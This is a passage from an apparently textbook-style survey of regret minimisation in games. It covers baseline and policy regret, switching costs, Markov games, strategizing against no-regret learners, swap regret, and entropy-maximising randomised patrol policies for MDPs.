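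Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, reducing the baseline regret from 100 to 10 raises the other regret from 100 to 1,000. Reducing it to 1 raises the other regret to 10,000, the most a learner can lose. With full information, the corresponding figure was 315. Lattimore gives the example of a company that is trying new strategies and wants an especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. If the company learns only from the strategies it uses, it must give up almost all the benefit of looking for a better one to get that small regret.

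### A baseline that explores

Lattimore's argument depends on a baseline that gives the learner no information about the other actions. It doesn't apply to the mixed baseline that Müller and colleagues use, which plays every action with probability at least δ. The learner can gather information about every action by following this baseline, which adds nothing to its baseline regret. Minimax policies are often mixed in this way. In rock-paper-scissors δ is 1/3, and for the guard it is 1/4.

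Their algorithm runs Phased Aggression on the same kind of loss estimates as Exp3. These estimates can become very large when an action's probability is close to zero. Until the final phase, the baseline keeps at least half the weight, so no action's probability falls below δ/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/δ. The algorithm can therefore use the estimates to decide when to end a phase. If α reaches 1, it plays ordinary Exp3 from then on.

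Müller and colleagues prove that the baseline regret is at most 1 and the overall regret is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. When δ is 0.01 and T is 10,000 rounds, √T/δ is also 10,000, so the bound on overall regret becomes useful only in much longer games.

They also prove that an opponent can force any algorithm with constant baseline regret to an overall regret of order √(T/δ), minus a smaller term. If the baseline plays some action only a fraction δ of the time, the learner can try it about δT times without adding to its baseline regret. With that many tries it can detect a difference in loss of about 1/√(δT) per round, and missing such a difference for T rounds adds √(T/δ) to its overall regret. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is a tenth of the algorithm's guarantee. If the losses are random, a second algorithm in the same paper matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic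 factors and a term that grows only with ln T.

The method also works in extensive-form games, with regret of order √(XH³T)/δ, where X is the number of information sets and H is the number of moves in a game. The term δ is a lower limit on the product of the player's own action probabilities along any path. With two options at each of ten decisions, δ can't be more than 1/1,024, so the bound weakens quickly in longer games.

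A minimax policy may also never use some actions, which makes δ zero. The player can leave those actions out. The baseline guarantee still holds, but the algorithm competes only with policies that use only the remaining actions. In Kuhn poker, this raises δ from zero to 1/3.

Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm in Kuhn poker over 1,000 rounds, with five runs of each match. They compared it with the minimax policy and online mirror descent, a version of Hedge for game trees. In matches among the three, neither the new algorithm nor the minimax policy lost money, and both won a significant amount from mirror descent.

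One flawed opponent always bluffed with the jack but otherwise played the minimax policy. Minimax play won nothing against it. The new algorithm also won almost nothing at first, then won at close to the best possible rate. Mirror descent lost money at first and later won at the same rate as the new algorithm. Another opponent played at random in 5% of rounds and used the minimax policy in the rest. Mirror descent lost money to this opponent throughout, while the new algorithm won steadily.

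Restricting the new algorithm to minimax actions was a disadvantage against very weak play. When the opponent played at random half the time, mirror descent eventually overtook the new algorithm because mirror descent could use every action. Kuhn poker is very small, so these tests are weak evidence of how long the cautious early phases would last in a larger game.

The baseline guarantee also holds against adaptive opponents, but such an opponent could return to minimax play as soon as the algorithm starts to exploit her. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a learner can win from adaptive opponents in zero-sum games while keeping the guarantee.

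### COMPASS-Hedge

Phased Aggression requires R in advance, and a safe choice is the worst-case bound, which is of order √T. In the stochastic case, Hedge's actual regret may be far smaller, so Phased Aggression requires much more evidence against the baseline than necessary. This is why the guard spent more than 6,000 nights on a smuggler whose pattern never changed.

COMPASS-Hedge, which Hu and colleagues published in 2026, estimates R as it goes. It starts with an estimate of 2 and runs Phased Aggression with that figure. When Hedge's observed regret exceeds the estimate, the algorithm at least doubles it and starts again with a small α. It doesn't need to know T, the gap Δ or whether the losses are random. Hu and colleagues prove three guarantees, where log is the logarithm and constants are omitted:

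- baseline regret of order log² T;
- overall regret of order √(T log K) × log² T in the adversarial case;
- overall regret of order (log K × log² T)/Δ in the stochastic case.

The abstract describes the baseline regret as constant up to logarithmic factors, but those factors matter in a short game. At 10,000 rounds, log² T is 85, not much less than the 100 for √T. The adversarial bound for three actions is about 8,900 at that length, close to the maximum possible loss.

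The extra factors arise because the algorithm may revise its estimate about log T times, and each attempt can add about log T to the baseline regret. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the result of having to guess the right scale. A learner that knows the scale in advance can achieve constant baseline regret. They suggest that a different family of update rules, which measures each action's reward relative to the baseline's, might remove the extra factors, but nobody has yet proved that it can keep all three guarantees.

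The theorem assumes full information because Lattimore's result rules out the baseline guarantee for a single-action baseline under bandit feedback. Hu and colleagues argue that full information is natural in areas such as finance, where the returns on all assets are public at the end of each day. The stochastic guarantee also requires a single best action.

The adversarial guarantee assumes that the opponent reacts only weakly to the learner. The history of play may change an action's expected loss in round t by at most εₜ, and these amounts may total at most a constant times √n over any n consecutive rounds. If the constant is 1, an opponent could change the expected losses by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. A smuggler who switches gates whenever the guard's habits change would break this condition. If the permitted reactions instead total order T^γ over T rounds, with γ between 1/2 and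 1, the regret bound rises to the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. Hedge's own regret bound needs no limit on the opponent's reactions.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used a random zero-sum game with three actions for the opponent and 12 for the learner. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as √T, whether the baseline was the minimax policy or a uniform mixture. The opponent alternated between two fixed policies regardless of what the learner did. Hu and colleagues also lowered the threshold for ending a phase from twice the estimated regret to a tenth of it. The proof of the baseline guarantee relies on the higher threshold, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithm that the theorem describes.

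A second experiment kept the original threshold and used daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. The baseline was SPY, a fund that tracks the index. One unit of loss equals 20 percentage points of return, summed over days. COMPASS-Hedge's regret against SPY levelled off at about 0.15, while ordinary Hedge's rose above 1. Against NVIDIA, the best stock in hindsight, COMPASS-Hedge and SPY both had a regret of 20 to 20.5, compared with 21 to 21.5 for Hedge. COMPASS-Hedge therefore stayed close to the baseline, but over the ten years it did slightly worse than holding the fund.

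## Opponents who react to the learner

External regret holds the opponent's actual moves fixed, so a learner can have low regret and still earn far less than it could have when the opponent reacts to its choices. Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price every week. If both prices are high, each shop earns 3, and if both are low, each earns 1. If the prices differ, the shop with the low price earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One shop is the learner, and its rival always copies the price the learner charged the week before.

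In any single week, the low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so Hedge soon charges it almost every week. The rival copies the low price, and the learner earns about 1 a week. Always charging the high price would have earned almost nothing against the rival's actual prices, so the learner has little external regret. But if the learner had charged the high price from the start, the rival would have copied it, and both would have earned 3 a week.

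### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes such reactions into account. Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the learner's loss in round t after playing actions a₁ to aₜ, and E for an average over the learner's random draws. Then

policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − min over a of Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

External regret replaces the last term with

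min over a of E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)],

which is the loss from secretly playing a while the opponent goes on reacting to the original moves. The two measures coincide if the opponent is oblivious. In the shop example, policy regret is about 2 a week. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its external regret without learning anything useful, by provoking the opponent into responses that make every alternative look just as bad.

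They also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner plays action A with probability p in the first round. The opponent sets every action's loss to 0 in that round. In all later rounds, it sets every action's loss to 1 if the learner played A first, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, the learner plays one of them first with probability at least one half, so an opponent that targets that action can cause a policy regret of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. External regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round.

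An opponent can also target a particular algorithm. If she calculates Exp3's current probabilities and sets each action's loss equal to its probability, the probabilities become nearly equal, and with two actions Exp3 loses about half a unit per round. A learner who always played the same action would lose very little, because the opponent would be simulating Exp3's response to the losses, and the simulation would lower that action's probability and therefore its loss.

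*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the converse question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. In the shop example, it does not. A learner who always charges the high price has almost no policy regret, but its external regret is 2 a week, because undercutting the rival's high prices would have earned 5 a week instead of 3. Customers would prefer the learner with low external regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews proposals for regulators to look for collusion by checking the regret of sellers' pricing algorithms.

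### Opponents with limited memory

The opponent who punishes the first move never forgets it, but Arora and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible again if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For the rival shop, m = 1.

Their method divides the game into blocks of τ rounds. An ordinary algorithm such as Exp3 chooses one action for each block and afterwards receives only the block's average loss. With blocks of 20 weeks, a high-price block earns at least 2.85 a week on average, even after a low-price block. A low-price block earns at most 1.20, because the learner can undercut the rival only in the first week. The algorithm therefore learns to charge the high price.

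If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block lasts τ rounds. The second allows for the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. The last covers any rounds left over. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For Exp3, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and the policy regret is then of order T^(2/3). With three actions, m = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,660, compared with 257 for Exp3's external regret. Over a million rounds it is about 35,500, so the bound per round falls from 0.17 to 0.036.

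The algorithm doesn't need m as an input, but its bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If m is known, the learner can ignore the first m losses in each block and then choose a block length that makes the bound grow more slowly with m.

For COMPASS-Hedge, Hu and colleagues assume that the opponent doesn't react strongly, instead of limiting its memory. The opponent can remember everything. Neither condition implies the other. The rival shop has a very short memory, but it reacts too strongly for COMPASS-Hedge's guarantee to apply.

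### Switching costs and the T^(2/3) rate

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could bring policy regret down to order √T. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed that no method can do so under bandit feedback, even against a simple opponent with m = 1 who fixes all the losses in advance and adds 1 to the learner's loss for every change of action. Known algorithms still achieve regret of order √T against this opponent with full information, but under bandit feedback every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order K^(1/3) T^(2/3)/log T.

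A rough calculation shows where the power 2/3 comes from. Suppose one of two actions is better by ε per round. If each comparison between them requires a switch, the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better action. If it switches less often, it may lose εT over T rounds. The loss from switching equals the loss from not switching enough when ε = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100.

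The hard part of the proof is constructing losses that force the learner to switch actions every time it compares them. Dekel and colleagues gave all actions a common base loss that changes over time, and made one action slightly better than the rest. A learner who sees a low loss can't tell whether the action is good or the base happens to be low. Drawing the base independently each round wouldn't work, because the learner could play each action for a long stretch and compare averages. An ordinary random walk would drift outside the permitted range of losses.

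They therefore linked rounds at several distances. Writing t in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0 gives the number of an earlier round, and the base for round t is that round's base plus fresh noise. For example, round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then the start. Each base is the sum of only a few noise terms, so it stays in range, and the learner gets little information from each switch.

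This result also applies to learners without switching costs. Any algorithm with regret of order √T in that setting, such as Exp3, must change its action in a large share of the rounds against some loss sequences.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, claims to have found the exact rate, up to a constant factor:

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K).

If the proof is right, playing a single action in each block is not quite optimal. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the logarithmic term is about 4. Gan's learner can switch up to four times within a block. It compares the losses just before and just after a randomly timed switch, since the common base has the least time to change between them. After a high loss, it is also more likely to try another action briefly, which offsets an error caused by choosing actions one block at a time.

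### Games with states

In a Markov game, the opponent's reactions can depend on everything that has happened in the current episode. Earlier algorithms could guarantee the learner close to the value of the game. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, wanted the learner to do as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, but found that even low external regret is not always achievable against opponents that react this way.

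Suppose an opponent lets the learner score only if its last 20 moves, each left or right, match a secret code. There are about a million possible codes, and the learner gets no hint until it finds the right one. The opponent never changes her policy, but the learner can't see how her next move depends on earlier play. Liu and colleagues proved that in episodes of H steps, such opponents can force regret of order min(T, 2^H) over T episodes, even in games with very few states and actions. The problem remains even if the opponent picks at random each episode from just H policies that ignore past play.

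The learner can do much better if the opponent reveals her whole policy after each episode. The learner's regret against the best policy that depends only on the current state and step is then of order √(H⁴S²AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of pairs of actions. But the computation may still be infeasible. If the comparison also includes policies that depend on past play, the exponential bound applies again unless the opponent chooses from a small set of policies.

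*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in these games. The opponent sees the learner's policy for the current episode before responding, and may also remember policies from earlier episodes. The table gives the paper's main results, where the learner has A actions and the opponent has B.

| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
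|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least order T |
| Limited memory, response rule may change | At least √T times a factor exponential in episode length |
| Limited memory, fixed response rule | At least order min(T, A^(HS)) |
| Responds only to the current policy, by a fixed and consistent rule | At most order H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT), ignoring logarithms |

A fixed response rule is not enough because the opponent could treat every policy differently. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵, and the learner might have to try most of them. A consistent opponent responds similarly to similar policies, so the learner can use the response to one policy to predict the response to another. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the last bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 26,000 episodes in the same example. Regret is still of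 order √T if the consistent opponent remembers several episodes, but the bound gets worse when some states are hard to reach.

If the opponent does what is best for herself, the best fixed policy in this comparison earns the learner's commitment value. A learner with low policy regret therefore finds out how to commit well without knowing the opponent's payoffs in advance.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the √T rate to games where neither player sees the full state. The result depends on several assumptions:

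- the opponent follows a fixed response rule and remembers at most m episodes;
- her response changes only slightly if the learner's policy, as far as she could infer it from her own observations, changes slightly;
- short runs of the learner's observations are enough to tell different models of the game apart.

The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data, assumes the most favourable one is true, and plays the best policy for that model. It keeps each policy for a limited number of episodes (up to 2, 4, 8 and so on), but stops early if the data contradict the model. Because it changes policy rarely, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order mH log T to the regret. Arora also proves that regret must be at least of order √(dT), where d measures the complexity of the set of possible models. This holds even if the learner sees the full state and the opponent never reacts.

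These √T rates don't contradict Dekel and colleagues' result, because its proof needs losses that keep changing. Here the game and the opponent's response rule are fixed, so old data remain useful and the learner doesn't have to keep switching to make fresh comparisons.

### Steering a learner

An opponent who knows the learning rule can plan her moves to influence what the learner does later. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much such an opponent, here called the leader, can earn against a learner whose average external regret falls to zero.

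She can always earn close to her commitment value, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs. She plays the mixture she would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly the best one. The learner soon settles on that response, since any other would add to its regret. In the earlier variant where the smuggler only wants to get through, the guard doesn't need to announce that he stands at A 51% of the time, because a smuggler who learns from experience will come to use B anyway.

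In the long run, the leader can't do better than her commitment value against a learner with only two actions, such as this smuggler, but she sometimes can against a learner with three. In the following game, based on an example by Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

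The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays Top at least half the time, she earns at most zero on average whether the learner plays Left or Right. Her commitment value is therefore zero.

Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

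| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Middle, Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 0.9 per round, although her commitment value is zero. In the last 450 rounds the learner should have played Middle, but Middle's total was still low from the first half. The learner ends with a total of zero, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret.

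This rule has high regret against other opponents, but the same plan also works on algorithms with low external regret. Deng and colleagues proved this for mean-based learners, such as Hedge and Exp3, which rarely play an action whose total reward is far behind the best. With a small enough reward in place of the learner's 0.1, the leader's average approaches 1 per round in a long game.

A mean-based learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on its running totals, so the leader can treat them as a state and plan how to change it. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best plan. Hartline credits Braverman and colleagues with an earlier example, from 2018, in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take the buyer's entire gain from trade, which is more than a monopolist could get with the best fixed price.

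### Swap regret

The learner in the example would have done better by playing Middle in exactly those rounds where it played Right. Swap regret measures the gain from such changes. A swap rule φ names a replacement for each action, which may be the action itself, and

swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)],

where aₜ and yₜ are the learner's and leader's actions and u is the learner's payoff. External regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the example, replacing Right with Middle and keeping Left would have earned another 450, so the swap regret is 450.

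Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's average swap regret falls to zero, the leader's average payoff can't stay above her commitment value. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the frequencies of the leader's actions form a mixed strategy. With no swap regret, Right must be a best response to that strategy, so the leader earned no more in those rounds than if she had committed to it and the learner had responded with Right. The same applies to each of the learner's other actions.

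Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. Such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it starts to play Right in round 551, the record for Right is empty, and each further round of Bottom adds 1 to Middle's lead over Right in that record. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the leader then loses 2 per round.

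In the special case of two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. The only possible swaps are always playing one of the actions and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing each one, so it is small if both of those gains are small.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for a learning rule to be safe from manipulation in every game. If some sequence of payoffs gives a learning algorithm a swap regret of R, there is a game in which a leader can earn R/2 more than her commitment value over the whole match. That game may be unusual, since the leader needs 2^N actions if the learner has N.

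Even a learner with low swap regret can be exploited for many rounds. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are zero. The leader's commitment value is zero, because the learner prefers Right whenever she might play Up. But the learner loses at most ε per round by playing Left, so if its average swap regret is r, the leader can earn up to r/ε per round. If ε is 0.01 and total swap regret after T rounds is √T, the leader could still be averaging 0.5 per round after 40,000 rounds.

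Low swap regret is also not enough in extensive-form games or in games where players have private information. Hartline cites 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showing that learners need stronger guarantees in these games.

A leader may do worse against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than her commitment value. Learners with low regret need not settle on a Nash equilibrium, and their actions can stay correlated in ways that hurt her. She can still guarantee a lower amount, which is what she would earn if she committed to a strategy and the learners played a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal can coordinate their actions.

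### Why zero-sum games are different

In the three-action game, the leader earned 900 and the learner lost nothing, but in a zero-sum game the leader can gain only what the learner loses. Low external regret limits that loss. The guard who used Hedge for 10,000 nights could lose at most 177 more than under minimax play, even if the smuggler knew the algorithm.

The guard can still lose more than he would have under another policy. Suppose the smuggler takes the footpath on the first night, and the guard loses 0.2 wherever he stands. If the guard stood at A that night, the smuggler uses the footpath forever. If the guard stood at B, the smuggler then chooses gate A a quarter of the time and gate B otherwise, and the guard loses an average of 0.75 a night at either gate.

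A guard who follows the minimax policy starts at B with probability 0.25. His average external regret is zero and his expected loss never exceeds the value of the game, but his expected policy regret is 0.25 × 0.55 × 9,999, or about 1,375. No algorithm could have determined on the first night which gate he should choose.

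## Randomised patrols and routes under observation

The opponents in the last two sections responded to the learner round by round. A burglar, smuggler or attacker more often watches a patrol for weeks and then acts once. Planners who don't know what the watcher wants can make the patrol as unpredictable as its other duties allow. If they know roughly what each target is worth to both sides, they can instead calculate the patrol probabilities that work best when the watcher has observed them.

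### Entropy and its price

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a choice with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. A certain choice has an entropy of 0, a fair coin 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options 2 bits. Entropy is also a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs to find out what was chosen.

Suppose an agent chooses between an action with a reward of 10 and one with a reward of 8. If it takes the worse action with probability p, its expected reward is 10 − 2p.

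| Entropy (bits) | Probability of the worse action | Expected reward | Cost of the last quarter bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 9.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 9.78 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 9.57 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.57 |

The first half bit of entropy reduces expected reward by 0.22, and the second reduces it by 0.78. Rare deviations add a lot of uncertainty for the reward they give up: raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 0.06 bits, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.50 adds almost nothing. With more than two actions, the way to reach a given entropy with the least loss of reward is to make each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its reward, the same form that Hedge uses for past losses.

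### Unpredictable policies for an MDP

In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (2006), Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues apply this trade-off to MDPs. Their main example is a drone that earns rewards for surveying a region while unknown people on the ground look for a way to do harm. They assume the adversary knows the drone's policy and current state, so only the random draw of the next action is hidden.

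An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear programme. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and α(j) the number of times it starts in state j. The agent chooses x to

maximise Σₛ Σₐ r(s, a) x(s, a), subject to Σₐ x(j, a) − Σₛ Σₐ P(j | s, a) x(s, a) = α(j) for every state j, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The constraint requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing x(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a there. The programme has a deterministic solution, which an observer can predict perfectly.

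Paruchuri and colleagues therefore maximise entropy instead, and turn the reward into a constraint: Σₛ Σₐ r(s, a) x(s, a) must be at least some threshold E_min. Their measure, weighted entropy, adds up the entropy of the action choice in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. For one start it is

H_W = −Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) log [x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)].

Linear programming can't handle the logarithm, but a solver can still find the true maximum in polynomial time. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) proves this by showing that the problem is convex. Paruchuri and colleagues had mistakenly believed that H_W was neither convex nor concave, which would mean that a solver might get stuck at a policy that is only better than its neighbours. One way to see why the problem is convex is to imagine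 an agent that secretly tosses a coin to choose between two policies. An observer who can't see the coin finds the agent's actions at least as hard to predict, on average, as one who can. Mixing two solutions therefore never gives less than the average of their entropies.

### Two linear shortcuts

Paruchuri and colleagues thought the exact problem was intractable, so they devised two approximate methods that need only linear programming. Both start from a highly random policy, usually one that takes every action with equal probability, and use a number β between 0 and 1 to set how much of its randomness to keep.

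CRLP requires x(s, a) ≥ β x̄(s, a), where x̄ gives the visit counts of the random policy. They prove that the solution is simply

(1 − β) x\* + β x̄,

where x\* is the solution with the highest reward. The visit counts are the same as if the agent had drawn one of the two policies at the start and followed it throughout. The reward therefore falls in a straight line as β rises, and the agent can calculate the β it needs:

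β = (best reward − E_min) / (best reward − reward of the random policy).

CRLP's drawback is that it makes the agent visit every state at least β times as often as the random policy would, even states that offer no benefit. BRLP only requires that, whenever the agent is in a state, it takes each action with at least β times the random policy's probability. With four actions and β = 0.4, each action has a probability of at least 0.1. There is no formula for the right β, so BRLP searches for it by solving a linear programme for a trial value, checking the reward, and halving the range of possible values each time.

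The table shows the rewards and entropies that Paruchuri and colleagues found for one example, with entropy in the paper's own units.

| β | CRLP constraint: reward | CRLP constraint: entropy | BRLP constraint: reward | BRLP constraint: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29.14 | 3.10 | 28.57 | 4.24 |
| 0.4 | 26.29 | 5.44 | 25.57 | 6.82 |
| 0.6 | 23.43 | 7.48 | 22.84 | 8.69 |
| 0.8 | 20.25 | 9.87 | 20.57 | 9.88 |

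At β = 0.4, BRLP earns 0.72 less reward than CRLP but has 1.38 more entropy. Because the rewards differ, this doesn't show which method is better. Interpolating between BRLP's first two rows gives an entropy of about 6.2 at a reward of 26.29, well above CRLP's 5.44. The two rewards in the last row appear to be swapped, because CRLP's reward is linear in β and would be 20.57 at β = 0.8.

On ten random drone problems with 28 to 40 states, maximising weighted entropy directly gave about 10% more entropy than BRLP, but BRLP ran about seven times faster. CRLP was four times faster than BRLP but gave about 18% less entropy. An agent willing to accept half the maximum reward could reach the highest possible entropy with any method except CRLP. There is now less reason to use the faster methods, because Savas and colleagues solved the weighted-entropy version of a larger problem in at most 155 seconds,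 compared with 92 for BRLP.

Randomising is harder for a team. Paruchuri and colleagues also studied two drones that must destroy a landmine on the left or right of a road. The drones can't communicate, but they must fire at the same side at the same time, and they are penalised heavily for firing at different sides. The algorithm starts with the best deterministic plan for the pair. It then randomises one drone's policy while holding the other's fixed, and alternates between them as it lowers the permitted reward step by step. Over three time steps, the pair reached an entropy of 1.06 when it had to keep 90% of the maximum reward and 3.62 when it had to keep half. In one case with a 70% threshold, cutting the penalty for mismatched shots to a twelfth raised entropy from 1.87 to 2.53.

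### What the simulated adversaries measured

To test whether entropy makes an agent harder to predict, Paruchuri and colleagues simulated an adversary that asks yes-or-no questions about the agent's action in each state. It starts with the most likely action and continues until it gets a yes or only one action remains. If four actions are equally likely, the adversary needs 2.25 questions on average. If one action has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it needs 1.5 questions.

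The number of questions the adversary needed rose steadily with entropy. At an entropy of 8, it needed about nine, summed over the states and weighted by visits. The relationship also held when the adversary cared about only some of the states. An adversary with slightly wrong probabilities never needed fewer questions on average than one with the correct probabilities. Its disadvantage disappeared when the policy was uniform, because the order of the questions no longer mattered.

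This is weak evidence about security. Entropy is already known to be a lower bound on the number of questions, so the curve was almost certain to rise. The simulated adversary also gained nothing from a correct answer, and a real intruder may get only one guess. Suppose a policy takes one route with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks evenly among 1,024 others. Its entropy is 6 bits, the same as an even choice among 64 routes. But a single guess succeeds half the time against this policy and less than 2% of the time against the even choice.

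### Entropy of whole routes

An observer on the ground usually sees where a patrol goes but not which action it chose. If two actions lead to the same place, choosing between them at random adds 1 bit of action entropy but makes the route no harder to predict. A drone that the wind may blow either way is hard to predict even if it always takes the same action.

Savas and colleagues therefore maximise the entropy of the whole path through the states. They show that it equals

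Σₛ ξ(s) L(s),

where ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and L(s) is the entropy of the next state. If every action has a certain result and different actions lead to different states, this is the same as weighted action entropy.

A patrol maximises the entropy of its route by favouring roads that lead to more routes, rather than by choosing evenly at each junction. Suppose it first turns left or right, and the left road later forks, so there are three routes. If the patrol tosses a fair coin at each junction, it uses the routes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it turns left two-thirds of the time and still chooses evenly at the fork, it uses each route a third of the time, which gives 1.58 bits.

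Path entropy can also rise without limit. An agent that waits in one place and leaves with probability 0.1 at each step takes ten steps on average, and its departure time has an entropy of 4.7 bits. With probability 0.01, it takes a hundred steps on average and the entropy is 8.1 bits. The researchers therefore limit the expected time for a task. In one grid of rooms with hazards, an agent limited to the minimum of 14 steps used only the shortest paths, while one allowed 60 steps spread its visits over much more of the grid. In a second grid, the agent had to pass through up to four checkpoints in order, with the same limit of 33 steps each time. Each added checkpoint reduced the entropy and the number of questions an observer needed. With three or four checkpoints, the agent had to follow an S-shaped route that left little room for randomness.

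Making the agent's path less predictable also meant accepting a lower success rate. In a random MDP with 200 states, five actions and three unsafe states, no policy could reach the target safely more than 75% of the time. When the required success rate was lowered to 50%, an observer needed about twice as many questions to follow the new method's path as to follow BRLP's. Part of that advantage comes from how the test measures predictability, because the observer guesses the agent's next state. BRLP randomises only actions, whereas the new method can also steer the agent into states where chance makes the next state hard to predict.

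The total entropy of a patrol that never ends usually grows without limit, so Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, maximise the average entropy per step instead. They object that an agent maximising total entropy, with the total required to stay finite, is unpredictable at first but then settles into a completely predictable routine. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a policy that maximises the average while completing the task with probability one.

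### Agents that see only part of their surroundings

A patrol with poor sensors may not know exactly where it is. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* that such a patrol can't have a higher maximum path entropy than one that sees its state, because the patrol with full information can always reproduce the same random behaviour.

Finding the best policy becomes much harder. According to *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), even deciding whether any policy meets the reward threshold is PSPACE-complete when play has a fixed end. PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be harder than any problem in NP. When play has no end and rewards are discounted, no algorithm can decide the question in every case. Both papers therefore limit the agent's memory to a fixed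 number of internal states and look for a policy that no small change would improve.

Hibbard and colleagues show that more memory can make an agent with limited information less predictable. In an example with 15 states, the agent gets no information about its position and must reach a target with certainty. With one memory state, it has to take the same action at every step, so its entropy is zero. Each further memory state lets it count one more step, which helps it time detours safely. Entropy rises up to five memory states and then stays level, below the maximum for an agent that can observe its position. In a simpler example with six states, two memory states were enough to match the fully informed agent at every reward threshold they tried.

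### A fair coin at the gates

The guard's game shows what entropy leaves out. If he simply maximises entropy, he tosses a fair coin each night.

| Guard's probability of standing at A | Entropy (bits) | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.25 |

Flipping a coin has the highest entropy but does worse than always standing at A, which has zero entropy. The minimax policy and its mirror image have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which gate they belong to, but the mirror image loses three times as much.

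A reward constraint can make this worse because it doesn't take the smuggler into account. Suppose the guard again collects tolls at B, and his employer insists on at least three-quarters of the maximum toll income. Under the entropy method, he is then at B three nights in four, as shown in the last row of the table.

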